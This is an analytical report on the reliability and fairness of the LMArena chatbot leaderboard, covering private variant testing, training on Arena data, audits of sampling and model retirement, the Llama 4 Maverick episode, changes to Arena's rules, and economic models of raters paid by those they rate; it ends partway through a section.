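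By Arena's formula, the variant with 1097 points should win about 55% of battles against the one with 1059. Cohere's internal tests had not produced a clear winner, so Arena gave the company information it lacked. Arena claims this benefit for private testing, and a developer would clearly want it.

### What an extra copy does in a crowded ranking

In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), four outside researchers at MIT, studied a simpler case with no private testing. In their analysis, a provider openly submits copies of the same model, all of them enter the ranking, and the provider cares only about how high its best one finishes. The researchers assumed that voters behave exactly as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, which favours Arena's method.

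They proved that entering an extra copy of a model still helps its maker when there are enough models and votes, and the model has a real but uncertain chance of coming first in some ranking the maker cares about. The copy gets its own random set of votes, and so another chance at a lucky score. It also adds a competitor, which can shift every other model's score up or down, but they showed that this effect becomes small as votes accumulate. In the simplest example, ten providers each enter one equally good model, so each has a 10% chance of winning. If one provider enters five copies instead of one, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or about 36%.

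To estimate how much extra copies of a model could raise its rank on Arena, researchers treated the scores published on 1 January 2026 as correct and simulated as many votes for each pair of models as Arena typically had. They then added between one and five copies of each model in turn. Some models rose seven or more places with a single extra copy. The gains were larger in categories such as coding, where Arena had no more than about 30 votes per pair, and they went to models whose scores were close to those of others.

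The number of places a model gains is therefore a poor guide to the size of the error. Hays and colleagues note that a ranker could use confidence intervals to declare ties, but that Arena was giving every model a separate rank at the time. Under that practice, differences well within the margin of error still determine which model ranks higher.

The MIT researchers agree with Arena that a provider cannot benefit from noise in its private test results if Arena computes the published score from fresh votes, leaving out those from the private test. They also propose a remedy for copies that enter the ranking openly. Each provider would first rank its own models, and Arena would then lower the score of any model that scored higher than one its provider had ranked above it. With two identical copies, the provider would have to choose its favourite before seeing the votes, so the other copy could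 no longer win by luck.

The researchers acknowledge that a provider might undermine this remedy by ranking its models dishonestly. For instance, it might place an open-weight model above a better closed one so that an unlucky result for the closed model could not hurt the open-weight model's chances in the open-weight ranking. The researchers suggest ignoring the provider's order once there are enough votes to separate two models clearly.

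### Training on Arena's conversations

A provider that tests more variants receives more of the users' conversations. Singh and colleagues report that Cohere's share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4% when it ran three variants instead of one. They also found that old prompts help predict new ones. Of the prompts Cohere received through Arena in December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January.

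To test the effect of training on Arena data, the researchers trained three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each copy trained for 1,300 steps of 128 examples, and only the mixture of examples differed. Examples from Arena battles made up 0%, 30% and 70% of the three mixtures, and the rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. The 70% mixture contained about 116,000 Arena examples. Cohere alone received 197,217 single-turn conversations through Arena between November 2024 and April 2025, so a mid-sized provider could plausibly gather prompts on that scale.

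The researchers then tested the copies on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 demanding English prompts that Arena's team selected from users' questions. The AI model GPT-4o compared each answer with one from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. As a control, they also gave the copies MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

| Arena's share of the training data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
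|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on ArenaHard more than doubled, a relative gain of 112%. LMArena objected that this didn't measure Arena scores, because ArenaHard uses only 500 prompts and an AI judge instead of human votes. Singh and colleagues defend the substitute by citing its 98.6% correlation with Arena's human rankings. But they later narrowed their claim. The first version of their abstract described the gain as "on the arena distribution", while the version published at NeurIPS says it was on ArenaHard.

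The small number of prompts is not much of a problem, because with 500 of them chance moves a win rate by about 4 percentage points in either direction, and the gain was 26 points. The AI judge is a more serious weakness. A high correlation across many models means that ArenaHard and human voters usually rank models in a similar order, but a particular change in training may not raise both scores equally. Arena battles contain answers from many other models, and a copy trained on them could pick up habits of style that GPT-4o rates more highly than people do.

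It would be hard to predict the size of the gain on Arena from this experiment. Under Arena's formula, a move from 23.5% to 49.9% would equal about 200 points, but Cohere's researchers started from a small base model, which had far more room to improve than a leading laboratory's finished model. They consider their estimate conservative because they didn't try to find the best settings and large providers probably have several times as much data. Since the three copies received no human votes, the experiment supports the direction of the effect much better than its size.

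MMLU is a multiple-choice exam that mostly tests knowledge, and a model can become much better at conversation without learning any new facts. The flat MMLU scores therefore don't necessarily mean that the gains were specific to Arena, which is how Singh and colleagues interpret them. A test with conversations from a different group of users would have been a better control.

Arena defends fitting models to its users' preferences. Its team wrote that if testing and data help models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing", according to the technology news site The Decoder. This defence is fair to the extent that Arena's users resemble the people who will use the model, which Singh and colleagues doubt. They describe a user base that leans towards software developers and may be unusually fond of puzzles, and they mention a sample of 33,000 prompts with dozens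 of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. Arena also capped prompts at 12,000 characters at the time, which excluded the long documents many businesses use.

New votes cannot correct for this kind of fitting, because they come from the same population of users. To detect it, a researcher would have to compare a model's rise on Arena with how well it performs for other people doing other work.

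## What audits of Arena's data found

In their April 2025 audit, Singh and colleagues examined whether every provider could test models privately on the same terms. They also measured how often Arena showed each provider's models and identified which models it stopped showing. Their ranking records cover 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025.

The audit's claims of favouritism depend little on the 2 million battles it is known for. Most of those battles come from datasets that Arena itself had released, with unreleased models removed, and Singh and colleagues used them mainly to trace changes in users' languages. They calculated data shares and retirements from 14,300 entries in the ranking's public history. For private testing and sampling rates, they had only 5,864 battles, which their program collected from Arena's website between January and March 2025, at about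 150 a day.

### Who tested in private

The program asked anonymous models who had made them. If a model kept naming the same company, the researchers attributed it to that company. Arena discards votes from battles that include such questions, so the questions should not have affected the ranking.

On the main text ranking, the researchers attributed 27 private variants to Meta, 10 to Google, 7 to Amazon and 2 to OpenAI. Meta had another 16 on the image ranking. The researchers found none from Anthropic or from any university, though they could not identify 14 models. Cohere later corrected the figures for Google, according to The Logic, a Canadian business news outlet.

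A model's answer about who made it can be wrong. Some of Arena's own experimental models answered that they were ChatGPT, and the researchers recognised them only by their labels. The count for Meta is also less certain because any company can build on Meta's Llama models, and the result may still identify itself as Llama. Seven of the 27 variants are doubtful because they identified themselves only one to four times each. The other 20 did so at least eight times, so Meta would have twice as many as Google even without those seven. Arena did not dispute the figure of 27 in its point-by-point reply.

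Meta was about to release Llama 4 during those months, so the count does not show that Meta usually tested the most. The evidence for earlier periods is circumstantial. A Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and a different Google model took first place a day later. Singh and colleagues doubt that one company could retake the lead so quickly without testing several versions at once. They may be right, but Google could also have had two models nearly ready.

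Arena replied that any provider could submit as many variants as it liked, "as long as we have capacity for it", and that large laboratories submit more because they make more models. It added that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as it had for xAI or OpenAI. In a post quoted in Live Science's *AI benchmarking platform is helping top companies rig their model performances* (2025), Arena said it had "always tried to honor all the evaluation requests".

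Cohere's nine tests are good evidence that a provider could get tests by asking. But Cohere says it didn't learn that others were testing several variants until November 2024, when it complained to Arena about something else, and it ran some of its own tests to study the practice. Providers who never asked may not have known that they could test several variants.

The critics called this an "unstated policy", and Arena answered that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. This part of the dispute is mostly about wording. Arena had published rules, but they evidently left unclear that every provider may test multiple variants, because Arena promised in the same reply to "explicitly state" this in future. Only Arena's records can show whether it ever turned down or delayed a small provider's request.

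Arena also stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a provider releases. Willison pointed out in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025) that a provider can still use the scores to choose which model to release. He wanted a footnote beside any model in first place, giving the number of variants the provider had tested and the scores of those it dropped.

### Who received the data

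Arena had collected roughly 3 million votes at the time, each comparing two answers, for a total of about 6 million answers. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's models accounted for 20.4% of this data and Google's for 19.2%. Closed models together accounted for 61.4%, the 83 open-weight models for 29.7%, and 41 models with fully open-source licences for 8.9%.

Arena objected that the critics had put open models at 8.8% when the true figure was 40.9%. The audit's two open categories add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. The two sides mainly disagree about whether "open source" should include models such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, which anyone can download but whose licences carry restrictions.

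A laboratory with many popular models will take part in many battles, so a large share of the data is not unfair in itself. But the prompts are useful for training, and providers had unequal access to them. A company that runs its own model for Arena necessarily sees every prompt the model receives. If another firm hosts the model, as often happens with open-weight models, the developer could request only 20% of the data from Arena, a limit Arena set.

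### How often models appeared

The audit's most quoted comparison is between the maximum sampling rates of Google and OpenAI, both 34%, and that of Reka, a small company, at 3.3%. A provider's maximum sampling rate is the highest share of one day's collected battles in which any one of its models appeared.

| Provider | Model | Appearances in the day's sample | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | "enigma" (unreleased) | 52 of 152 | 34.2% |
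| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 preview | 34 of 100 | 34.0% |
| xAI | "anonymous-test" (unreleased) | 22 of 100 | 22.0% |
| Meta | "gaia" (unreleased) | 27 of 151 | 17.9% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 29 of 179 | 16.2% |
| Allen Institute for AI | Tulu 3 8B | 6 of 175 | 3.4% |
| Reka | "margherita-plain" (unreleased) | 5 of 151 | 3.3% |

These samples are small. OpenAI's true rate that day could have been from about 25% to 43%. Choosing the maximum also exaggerates the gap, because Google, with about two dozen models in the sample, had many more chances of an unusually high day than Reka, which had one. Comparing averages over the three months would have been fairer. Still, chance could not explain 52 appearances in 152 battles if the true rate were 3%.

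Reka's rate was not especially low. If 60 models were active and Arena showed them all equally often, each would appear in 2 of every 60 battles, or 3.3%. The audit is therefore better evidence that Arena greatly oversampled some models than that it undersampled others.

Arena accepts that it favoured new and highly ranked models, and says that showing the best ones more often, "regardless of provider", gives users a better experience. Newness could explain GPT-4.5's 34%, which came the day after its release, but not why one unreleased model from Google appeared ten times as often as one from Reka. Google's model may have been much better, but outsiders cannot check because Arena did not publish the scores of unreleased models.

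The remaining disagreement is about the purpose of sampling. Singh and colleagues want Arena to use a rule its own researchers proposed in 2024, which favours pairs of models whose results are least certain. That would make the scores more accurate for a given number of votes, but visitors would see more weak models.

### Which models disappeared

Arena's public code listed 47 retired models. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models averaged ten or fewer battles between 3 March and 23 April 2025. They called all 205 "silently deprecated", meaning that Arena had almost stopped showing them without announcing it.

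The paper's own percentages imply that Arena dropped fewer than 205 models without notice. Arena had retired or nearly stopped showing 80% of closed models and 89% of open ones, which adds up to 205 only if officially retired models are included. Without those, about 167 remain, 60 closed and 107 open. Arena thus dropped closed and open models at fairly similar rates, but it dropped 87% of all open models without notice, compared with half of all closed ones. Part of this difference may come from companies shutting down their old closed models, which would give Arena an obvious occasion to list them as retired.

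Private testing may have added to the problem. Unreleased variants counted as new models, so they got extra battles, which left fewer for older public models.

Retirement can also make a ranking less reliable. Singh and colleagues simulated four models in 2,000 battles while the users' questions gradually changed from one kind to another. When they retired one model halfway through, the order of the four changed. They made the effect easy to see by having one model beat another 90% of the time on the first kind of question and 20% on the second. But Arena's questions did change, with the share of prompts in languages other than English rising from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that Arena retired in 2023 still has a score based mostly on English prompts.

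Arena largely conceded the complaint about notice. It promised to explain retirement more clearly and to mark retired models.

### Cohere's interest in the result

Eight of the paper's thirteen authors worked at Cohere or its research arm, Cohere Labs. Another worked at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit whose models Arena also ranks but, according to the paper, seldom showed.

The paper's introduction discloses Cohere's involvement. It lists the models Cohere had submitted and explains that the study began when Cohere suspected that Arena was showing Aya Expanse, a Cohere model, too rarely. The paper also labels Cohere's private variants as experiments.

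Disclosure lets readers look for bias, and there are signs of it in Cohere's case against Arena. The comparison of maximum sampling rates, the count of 205 silent retirements and the early claim of a 100-point gain from private testing all make Arena look worse than the underlying data do. These could be honest mistakes, but all three favour Cohere. Arena had just as strong an interest when it replied, so the safest findings are those it accepted anyway: providers tested several variants in private, Arena showed some models far more often than others, and it had not marked every retirement.

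### How few votes can decide first place

Huang, Shen and colleagues, who had no stake in Cohere's complaint, have since examined how many of Arena's votes they would have to remove to change the top-ranked model (*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, 2025). Most of the team was at MIT, but one member worked at IBM, which also has models on Arena.

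Trying every possible set of votes would take far too long. The researchers instead estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, removed the votes that contributed most, and recalculated the whole ranking to confirm that the order had changed. Their method can miss a smaller set that would also work, so the true minimum may be lower than these figures:

| Data | Votes or games removed | Share of the total |
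|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Arena, images | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Arena, web development | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Arena, search | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| Professional tennis | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench, expert judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

The text votes were cast when two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top two places. The two removed votes were losses by the second-placed version to models ranked 43rd and 45th, and without them it moved into first. Removing three votes was enough to change which models were in the top five. Rankings based on confidence intervals were also fragile, and in some cases a model lost its position as sole leader.

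Huang and colleagues suggest that the ranking from MT-bench, a fixed set of 80 questions, was more robust because experts judged answers to carefully written prompts. But MT-bench also compared only six models, and a wide gap between the top two would also make a ranking more robust. The basketball result shows that a ranking can be fragile simply because two competitors are close, even when there is no fault in the judging.

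This is a worst case, and removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. But Arena's filters discard far more than two votes, so when the top two models are nearly tied, a defensible change to a filter could change which one ranks first.

In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculated how many hidden variants a provider could have tested before its published lead stopped being convincing. The number depends on how alike the variants are, because near-copies give a provider fewer independent chances of a lucky score. In their example, Meta's 27 variants were equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent tries.

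In November 2026, Google's first-placed model led Meta's third-placed model by 17 points, or about 2.2 standard errors if the errors in the two scores are independent. In the usual one-sided test, a provider that has tested one model needs a lead of 1.6 standard errors, and one that has tested 27 variants would need between 2.3 and 2.8. Google's lead would be enough for one model but not for 27 variants. The higher threshold applies only if the votes that Google used to choose its model also count towards the published score.

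Yang and Chen did their main audit on a different ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard, which scores models on fixed tests. In 391 of the 394 pairs of neighbouring models they examined, the higher model's lead was too small to be convincing, even assuming no private testing. Much of the order in a long ranking is therefore noise, whether or not anyone has a conflict of interest.

### What would show an effect of payment

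The audit's records end in April 2025, and Arena sold its first evaluations that September. The audit can show that Arena treated providers unequally, or that they made unequal use of what it offered, but not that payment had any effect. Sponsorship does not explain the pattern well either. Google, whose subsidiary Kaggle was a sponsor, received a great deal of data, but OpenAI, whose only known support was access to its models, received slightly more.

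To test for an effect of payment, researchers would need a dated customer list and Arena's records of how it treated every provider before and after the first payments. The records would have to include requests for private tests (with any refusals and delays), the sampling rate Arena set for each model, and its reasons for retiring models. Yang and Chen note that no public source has a complete log of private variants.

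Suppose a provider's new models appeared in 8% of battles before it became a customer and in 12% afterwards, while the rate for non-customers stayed at 8%. The increase would be suspicious, but it could have other causes, because Arena shows strong models more often and laboratories probably buy most of their testing around a launch, when their models are new. Researchers would have to compare launches with other launches, and models with others of similar strength. They would also need the individual votes, including discarded ones, to recalculate the scores and find out whether any favouritism had changed the ranking.

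Outsiders could do part of this without Arena's records by comparing about 5,900 battles from before the first sale with about 5,900 from after it. Samples of that size would be large enough to detect a rise in a model's average sampling rate from 3% to 4%. Singh and colleagues have already collected the earlier sample.

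## Arena's written rules from 2024 to 2026

Arena's rules allowed much of what its critics objected to in 2025 and left most of the rest to its staff's discretion. Arena has since rewritten the rules several times, changing some practices and keeping others.

LMSYS (2024) posted the first policy on 1 March 2024 and revised it on 31 May. Willison (2024) quoted the clause on private testing on his blog on 30 April, so it predates the revision. Arena issued a new version in December 2024, a month after Cohere complained that its model appeared too rarely. Singh and colleagues believe the complaint partly prompted this version. LMArena amended the rules again in mid-2025, after the audit. The table also covers the version of 30 April 2026 and the one online in October 2026.

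| Subject | May 2024 | December 2024 to mid-2025 | April 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible models | Open weights, API or public service | Same, with third-party hosts labelled | Adds early release on Arena | First-party models available worldwide |
| Votes before listing | Until the rating settles | Same | At least 1,000 | Same |
| Private tests | Allowed; provider may withdraw | Same, with several variants open to all | Same | Same |
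| Scores from private tests | No label | No label | Preliminary until "enough" fresh votes | Same |
| Sampling of public models | No rule | Consistent rate | Typically uniform, more for new or leading models | Typically uniform, "with adjustments" |
| Retirement | A month after a model goes offline | Also after 3,000 votes if outdated; public list from June 2025 | At Arena's discretion; public list | Same |
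| Votes released to the public | 20%, with conversations | All votes behind the ranking, promised from July 2025 | "A fraction" of the data | Same |
| Data for the provider of a private model | Up to 20% of votes, published later | Up to 20% of votes | Conversations, no stated limit | Same |
| Funding | Gifts | Not mentioned by mid-2025 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Arena has become stricter about which models it lists. In mid-2025 LMArena still accepted services that ran on other companies' models, if the operator disclosed those models and kept the version fixed. By October 2026 Arena accepted only first-party models available worldwide. Arena also removes a newly launched model if its API, which lets other software use the model, doesn't stay open for 30 days.

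The rules on sharing data with providers have also loosened, but this change has drawn much less attention. In 2024 LMSYS promised to give providers only data that it would later publish, so their only advantage was getting it earlier. LMArena had dropped that promise by mid-2025, and the 20% limit was gone by April 2026. Providers can use the votes, which show which answers people preferred, to train their next models.

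Arena committed to a consistent sampling rate, but within three months of the December 2024 version of its rules, Singh and colleagues recorded rates for single models from about 3% to 34%. The April 2026 version explicitly allowed more battles for "new and/or leading public models". By October Arena had deleted that phrase and kept only a general reference to integrity and user experience, so readers can no longer tell from the rules which models benefit.

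Uniform sampling applies only to public models. For unreleased models, the rules require that every battle include at least one public model and that 20% of battles include only public models. Unreleased models could therefore take one side in 80% of battles and write 40% of the answers on the site. There is no evidence that their share comes near that, but the limit leaves a lot of room for laboratories with many variants to test.

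### The Llama 4 affair

In early April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. Its announcement, which Willison reproduced, advertised "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That score was high enough for second place, but it belonged to "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", a version tuned for conversation that Meta had submitted instead of the model it released.

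People who tried the public model soon noticed that it performed worse than the experimental model on Arena, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). On 8 April Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles, with the prompts, answers and votes. In them, the model gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. Arena then tested the public model, which ranked 32nd on 12 April. Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta's Maverick model* reported that it ranked below older models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o.

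The Decoder cautions that the scores of neighbouring models often differed very little, so the drop of 30 places may make the difference in scores seem larger than it was. The affair also exposed a limit of Arena's adjustment for style, which lowered the experimental model only from second place to fifth. Either the model had real advantages over the public version, or voters liked things about it, such as its tone, that a count of words, headings and lists doesn't capture.

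Arena blamed Meta in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, writing that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model. Meta told the news site The Verge that it experimented with all kinds of versions. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that no rule specifically forbade testing a customised model and that Meta had labelled it experimental. But Meta had not mentioned that the result did not apply to the model people could download.

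In a podcast interview that Willison quoted, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version that could be "way at the top", and that the released model had no such tuning. His account is first-hand evidence that a laboratory can tune a model to please Arena's voters, though he had a reason to belittle a ranking in which Meta's public model had done badly. It is also consistent with the audit's finding that Meta tested about 27 variants before the launch.

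Arena deserves more of the blame than it accepted in its statement. Its rules allowed Meta to test an unreleased model, but since 2024 they had limited the public ranking to models with open weights, an API or a public service. The experimental Maverick seems to have had none of these, and Arena's staff listed it anyway. Three weeks later, LMArena wrote that it had "always been our policy to only publish the results for publicly available models". That was the written policy, but Arena had just broken it for Meta, one of the largest companies in the ranking. Arena was not yet selling evaluations, so revenue from them cannot explain the lapse.

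In its April statement Arena promised to update its rules. The clearest remedy is in the April 2026 version but not in the mid-2025 one. A provider that wants a score before its model is public must now confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release, and announce publicly that the release will follow within two weeks of the score. If the two models differ, Arena removes the score until it can test the public one. Under this rule Meta would have had to release the experimental version, give up the early score or sign a false statement.

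The remedy has gaps, since Arena has not specified who compares the two models or how. The April 2026 version also let the provider of a public model choose its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. A provider could have used it to make an otherwise identical model chattier on Arena than elsewhere. By October, Arena had deleted the sentence that let providers choose the prompt, but had not replaced it with a ban.

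The rules also don't exclude experimental models. Arena's changelog lists five Amazon models with "experimental" in their names that joined the text ranking between October 2025 and March 2026. They were eligible if the public could use them, but the changelog doesn't show how each one qualified.

### From 2,000 fresh votes to "enough"

In its reply to the audit, LMArena promised to mark a model's score as "provisional" if the provider had tested more than 10 models in parallel before release. The label would stay until the model had collected 2,000 fresh votes. By the audit's original count for the text ranking, the rule would have affected Meta, with 27 variants, but not Google, with exactly 10.

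Arena introduced a different rule on 18 September 2025. Under this rule, Arena marks the score of any privately tested model as "preliminary" until "enough fresh votes" have come in after the release. The new rule is better in one respect, because it applies whether a provider tests one variant or 27. But it doesn't define how many votes are "enough", so nobody outside Arena can tell whether the label is removed at the same point for every model.

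Arena's paid service had gone on sale two days earlier. A label that casts doubt on launch-day scores doesn't help laboratories that want to advertise them, so this change counts slightly in Arena's favour. But leaving the threshold open gives staff a decision that a customer might want to influence.

Arena has not stated whether votes from the private test still count after the label is removed. They very probably do, because the rules require fresh votes but don't mention discarding old ones. Arena also assumes that the earlier votes are kept when it argues in *Feedback on Figure 7* that luck affects a score less as votes accumulate.

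One changelog entry supports this. On 12 July 2026, Arena recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in four rankings, using only votes from 1 July onwards. Arena can therefore restrict a score to recent votes. It gave no reason for the change, but it probably wouldn't have announced it specially if this were the normal procedure.

The difference matters most for a provider that tests many variants. Suppose it tests 27 identical variants with 2,000 votes each and releases the winner, whose score is about 16 points too high on average. If Arena keeps the old votes, 2,000 fresh ones only halve this bias, to 8 points. If Arena discards the old votes, the bias disappears, but the 95% interval is about ±15 points instead of ±11. The narrower interval is a respectable statistical reason to keep the old votes, but it would be misleading because it doesn't account for the 8-point bias.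 Waiting for 4,000 fresh votes and discarding the old ones would give the same ±11 without the bias.

An early score can also change for reasons other than luck. Arena added an OpenAI image model to its rankings on 21 April 2026 and revised the model's score two weeks later to reflect "Arena's full user base". This wording suggests that only some of Arena's users had produced the first score.

### The critics' five recommendations

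Singh and colleagues asked Arena's staff for five changes before publishing the audit. Arena has adopted one change and part of another, but has not adopted the other three. In its reply, Arena promised less than they had asked for, and it has largely kept those promises, except on the number of fresh votes.

Arena has not adopted the critics' proposal to permanently publish the results of all private variants and stop providers from withdrawing any. Under the current rules, a provider can still withdraw a private test at any time, and Arena still gives the results only to the provider. In a 2025 post, LMArena defended publishing only the scores of public models because readers can try those models and check the results themselves. This is a good reason to keep unreleased models out of the ranking, but it doesn't justify hiding how many were tested. Anonymity protects a product before its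 launch, but once the model is out, Arena could publish the details that Willison asked for without revealing how the variants differed.

**Arena has not adopted the recommended limit on the number of variants.** The audit's introduction suggests a maximum of three per provider at a time. Arena's only stated limit is its "system's constraints", and it gives no number. A cap of three would cut the expected gain from luck by more than half compared with 27 variants, but a provider could still test 27 by running nine rounds of three. The audit's fuller recommendation would prevent this by setting the cap for each model launch. It would also apply the cap to the whole company, so that a provider could not test more variants by submitting models of different sizes.

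Arena did not adopt a proposal by Singh and colleagues to retire the lowest-scoring 30% of models in each of three groups (closed, open-weight and fully open-source) once their scores had settled. Singh and colleagues objected that Arena's December 2024 criteria for retiring models were too vague to audit. Arena could retire a model after 3,000 votes if there were two newer models "in the same series and/or" if more than three providers offered a better model at the same price or less. Arena had not defined a series, and the "and/or" left unclear whether one condition was enough.

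The current criteria are even vaguer. Arena lists its reasons for retiring models only as examples, and it no longer specifies a number of votes or of competing providers. If closed models are stronger on average, however, the critics' quota of equal percentages would remove some closed models that users prefer to the open ones that stay. Arena could reasonably reject the quota, but that would not justify leaving its own criteria so vague.

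**Sampling to reduce uncertainty: partly adopted.** The critics asked Arena to use a formula that its own researchers had published in 2024:

chance of showing a pair ∝ √(v/n) − √(v/(n + 1))

Here n is the number of votes the pair already has, and v measures how much its results vary. The formula estimates how much one more vote would reduce the uncertainty about the pair. A pair with 100 votes would appear about 31 times as often as an equally variable pair with 1,000.

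Singh and colleagues found no evidence that Arena used the formula, and neither 2026 version of the rules mentions it. By default, Arena shows models at a uniform rate. Showing new models more often serves a similar purpose to the formula because new models have the fewest votes. Showing leading models more often does so only if they are also short of votes. Arena's reweighting of votes protects the scores from uneven sampling, but a provider whose models appear more often still receives more data.

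**Arena adopted the proposal to list removed models.** It has kept a public list of retired models since June 2025, and the changelog directs readers to it. But the critics had complained mainly about models that Arena had almost stopped showing without formally retiring them. They wanted these listed too, along with regular reports of how often each model appeared. Arena's commitment covers models "retired from battle mode", so a model that appears once in 10,000 battles might not be listed.

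### Customers and investors

LMSYS's rules once addressed conflicts of interest. The 2024 version ended with a list of questions, including "Who will fund this effort? Any conflict of interests?" LMSYS answered that it relied only on gifts of money, cloud credits or API credits, with "no strings attached". API credits pay for the use of a company's models, so some of the gifts presumably came from companies in the ranking. The answer gave little detail, but it did tell readers where the support came from.

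By mid-2025 LMArena had removed the question. Investors had just put in $100 million, so the old answer was no longer true, but LMArena did not write a new one. The two 2026 versions don't mention customers, payments or investors, and they don't bar staff who sell evaluations from decisions about sampling, retirement or the preliminary label.

Arena does mention money on other pages. It named its Series A investors in a news post (LMArena, 2026), and it mentions customers in two changelog entries, one on steerability and one dated 12 October 2026.

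The October entry describes a change to how Arena measures AI agents' use of the command line, where they control a computer by typing instructions. Arena had been counting the turns an agent needed to recover from an error, so an agent that made no errors got no credit. It now counts failures per command and has an AI model decide what is a failure. The old rules had missed some real errors and wrongly flagged other results, such as empty searches. Arena acknowledged that many models moved in the ranking as a result of the change. The reasons it gave are convincing, but readers cannot tell whether customers' models gained more than others, because the ranking doesn't identify Arena's customers.

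Arena could mark conflicts of interest with one symbol beside a model's name. Regulators already make credit rating agencies disclose such conflicts. Arena promised at the launch of AI Evaluations to ignore commercial interests when it evaluates released models, but it has not put that promise into its rules.

### What outsiders can check

Arena claims in its current rules that "anyone can audit our leaderboard using publicly released data". This is true of the arithmetic, since anyone can process a public set of about 140,000 votes with the open code that LMArena describes as the basis of all its rankings. The code's documentation includes an example that uses these votes.

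In 2024, LMSYS published the software for the whole site, so anyone could run a copy, and promised to disclose how it identified anomalous users and selected models. LMArena stopped maintaining that software after it became a company, and its current rules promise open code only for evaluation and ranking. Keeping the filters secret has some justification, since publishing how they spot fake votes would help people evade them. But outsiders then have to take Arena's word that the filters treat all providers alike.

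Access to votes has also changed. Singh and colleagues could use about 1.9 million public battles from Arena's first 21 months, but not the conversations. LMArena then promised to release every vote behind the public ranking from July 2025, "so the leaderboard can be reproduced". In its April 2026 rules, Arena promised only "a fraction of the data collected from the platform". It no longer promises to release every ranking vote, though it may still be doing so and withholding only conversations and private tests, which would fit both statements.

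A small fraction of the votes is of little use for checking the top of the ranking. The 140,000 public votes are less than 5% of the 3 million that Arena had collected by spring 2025, according to LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact*. A confidence interval based on a random 5% of the votes is about 4.5 times as wide as one based on all of them. The second-placed model in November 2026 had an interval of ±7 points, which would grow to about ±31. Since only 50 points separated first place from 23rd, an outsider with such a sample could confirm the broad order but not which model came first.

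Private tests are the hardest part to check. In 2024 LMSYS wrote that it "will" release votes on models that never reached the ranking, under the label "anonymous". In 2025 LMArena wrote that it "may" do so, and the 2026 versions of the rules don't mention releasing these votes. Researchers may therefore have to collect private battles from the website themselves, as Singh and colleagues did.

Outsiders could still test whether luck in private tests inflates launch scores without Arena's help, because Arena publishes a history of its scores going back to May 2023. If luck does inflate them, models that start with a preliminary label should lose more points in the following months than models that start without one. With 50 models in each group and about 1,000 votes behind each first score, chance alone would shift the difference between the average losses by only about 2 points. A gap of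 5 or 10 points would stand out, though researchers would have to check that the two groups were otherwise similar.

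## Economic models of raters paid by those they rate

Economists have studied raters paid by those they rate mostly through credit rating agencies, which grade bonds by the risk that the borrower will fail to repay. Since the early 1970s the agencies have charged mainly the borrowers, or issuers, an arrangement known as issuer-pays. After many top-rated mortgage securities collapsed in 2007 and 2008, the agencies defended themselves much as Arena does now, saying that deliberate leniency would have put their reputations at too much risk. Several economists built models to find out when that defence holds.

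### What a rater gains and risks by lying

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models an investment that is equally likely to be good or bad. Only a bad one can default. The rater posts its fee, studies the investment and receives a private signal of its quality that is usually right. It then shows the issuer a proposed grade, which need not match the signal. The issuer pays only if it publishes the grade, and no issuer pays to publish a bad one. An honest rater therefore earns nothing when its signal is bad.

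Sophisticated investors understand the rater's incentives and ignore its praise if they expect it to lie. Trusting investors, who may be fund managers whose pay hardly depends on how the investment turns out, take every grade at face value. If a highly rated investment defaults, everyone learns whether the rater lied, and a rater that lied loses its future business.

A rater with a bad signal thus weighs a certain fee against a possible loss. It stays honest while:

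gain from one favour < chance of exposure × future income lost

In Bolton and colleagues' model, the chance that a rating agency is caught lying about a bad investment is the chance that its bad signal was right, multiplied by the chance that a bad investment defaults. If those chances are 90% and 20%, the chance of being caught is 18%. Lying is more profitable when investors are more trusting, because an undeserved good grade then sells more of the investment and the issuer will pay more for it. Bolton and colleagues conclude that agencies are most likely to inflate ratings in a boom, when defaults are rare and investors check less. Better analysis has no clear effect on inflated ratings, because it makes a lie easier to prove afterwards but also makes a good grade more valuable to the people it deceives.

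In a two-period version of the model, the income at risk is what the rater could earn by lying in the second period. The fee then cancels out of the condition for honesty. With an 18% chance of exposure, the rater is honest in the first period only if it values the second more than 1/0.18, or about 5.6, times as much. A business near the end of a boom is unlikely to value the second period that highly.

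### The condition in numbers

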